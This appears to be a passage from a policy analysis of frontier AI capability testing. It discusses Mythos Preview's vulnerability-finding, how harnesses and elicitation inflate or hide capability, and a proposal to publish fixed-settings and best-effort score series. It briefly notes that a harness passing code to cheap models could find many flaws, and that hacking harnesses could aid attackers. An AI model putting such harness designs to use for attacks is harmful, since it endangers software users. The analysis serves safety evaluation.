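The evidence about finding new weaknesses is less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software.

The project also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the model and the spending changed together. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same organizations search the same code with an older model and the same budget. Epoch AI therefore couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a given amount of money.

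There is some evidence that older models could have found many of these vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. But a program already cleaned up with other tools has few flaws left for a better tool to find, so this case can't show how the models compare on ordinary software.

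The security startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognize several of the weaknesses Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had isolated the relevant code before showing it to the models, whereas Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's account, had worked through whole programs with little human guidance. AISLE's results show that smaller models can also recognize such flaws once someone has chosen which code to examine.

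A fair replication would give every model the same starting material and budget, and would also test them on code without flaws to count false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and distinguishes serious flaws from minor ones more accurately. Defenders need much less staff time to check such results.

The small models could still do harm. If a harness can pick out suspicious code and pass it to a cheap model piece by piece, the system may find many flaws that the model would miss by itself. AISLE's result is weak evidence of what the small models can do alone, but better evidence of what a well-designed system could do with them.

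### Why safety rules ask for the best harness

Safety testers have known for some time that a model can become more capable after its main training. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected published results for better prompts, tools, harnesses, selection among answers and fine-tuning. They estimated that getting the same improvement from training alone would have taken more than five times as much compute for most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

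These estimates come from the papers that introduced the techniques, so any weak baselines in those papers would inflate the estimates. But the policy argument doesn't depend on precise numbers. If outsiders can add such improvements cheaply after release, a developer should stop some distance short of a dangerous level of capability. Davidson and colleagues called this distance a safety buffer.

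Later rules are meant to include the improvements in the test. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI committed to approximate the full capability a relevant attacker could extract, by using the model's highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available harnesses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also calls for suitable harnesses, so that tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for signatories to match the elicitation skills of relevant attackers and the tools of the model's expected use. It mentions harnesses, computation during the test, prompts and fine-tuning.

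This standard is hard to meet. Anthropic ran its main hacking tests of Mythos Preview with the reasoning mode off, although the model had a tool for writing down its thoughts. In external hacking tests, the model's performance was still improving at the token limit, and Anthropic rightly described those results as lower bounds. Time was short in tests of research ability.

Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion of risk when the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. A much better harness can make an existing model just as dangerous without a release. Regular risk reports may eventually cover this danger, but only if someone retests the old model with the new harness.

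The system card for Mythos Preview contains a small example. In one task, the model has to make a piece of GPU code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work:

| | Standard harness | Experimental harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 190-fold | 427-fold |
| Mythos Preview | 399-fold | not reported |

In the standard harness, only Mythos Preview, the newer model, passes the 40-hour mark. In the experimental harness, Opus 4.6 passes it too, and does better than Mythos Preview did in the standard one. A tester who used only the standard harness would have concluded that the ability was new in Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not use these results in its decision about the threshold, but a tester could make the same mistake with a more dangerous task.

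### Comparing the two mistakes

Overestimating a model's ability can delay a useful product, keep a tool from defenders or focus attention on the wrong company. Missing a dangerous system can do far more damage, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them. If missing the danger would do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary restriction, restricting the model is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

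This favors generous elicitation in safety tests, but careful attribution still matters, because crediting the new model too much can cause a tester to miss a dangerous system. In the GPU example, a regulator who credited the whole gain to Mythos Preview might restrict that model and leave Opus 4.6 available, together with a harness that brings it past the same mark. And if regulators restrict several models over abilities that came from larger budgets or faulty graders, companies will have good reason to dispute the next warning.

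A company can also make the opposite mistake and credit its harness for a gain that came from the model. It may then assume that it can control the danger by keeping the harness private, but other people can build a similar harness and get the same result.

### Publishing two series

A developer could avoid much of this confusion by publishing two sets of scores. For the first, it would keep the harness, token limits, test questions and grader fixed and run every model under those conditions. For the second, it would make the best effort it could with each model. The worked example with scores of 50 and 65 would then look like this:

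| | Fixed settings | Best effort |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, at its release | 50 | 50 |
| Old model, retested | 50 | 60 |
| New model | 54 | 65 |

The first column shows how much the new model adds in the old harness. The second shows what people can do with each model now, which is what a safety decision requires. The middle row matters most because without it, the best-effort series would jump from 50 to 65, and the whole 15-point gain would appear to come from the model.

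The fixed series will sometimes mislead. An old harness can lower a new model's score, as CORE-Agent apparently did with Opus 4.5, and an old token limit may cut off long tasks. A low score in the fixed series should therefore never count as evidence that a model is safe. The developer would have to replace the settings every year or two and run several models under both the old and new settings, as METR did when it changed its tasks.

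Retesting also costs money, and publishing an effective hacking harness could help attackers. A developer can publish the score and give the harness only to trusted evaluators. It can limit the cost by retesting old models only when a new harness brings a large gain or a score comes close to a safety threshold. The GPU result for Opus 4.6 met both conditions, and testing Mythos Preview in the experimental harness would have taken one more set of runs.
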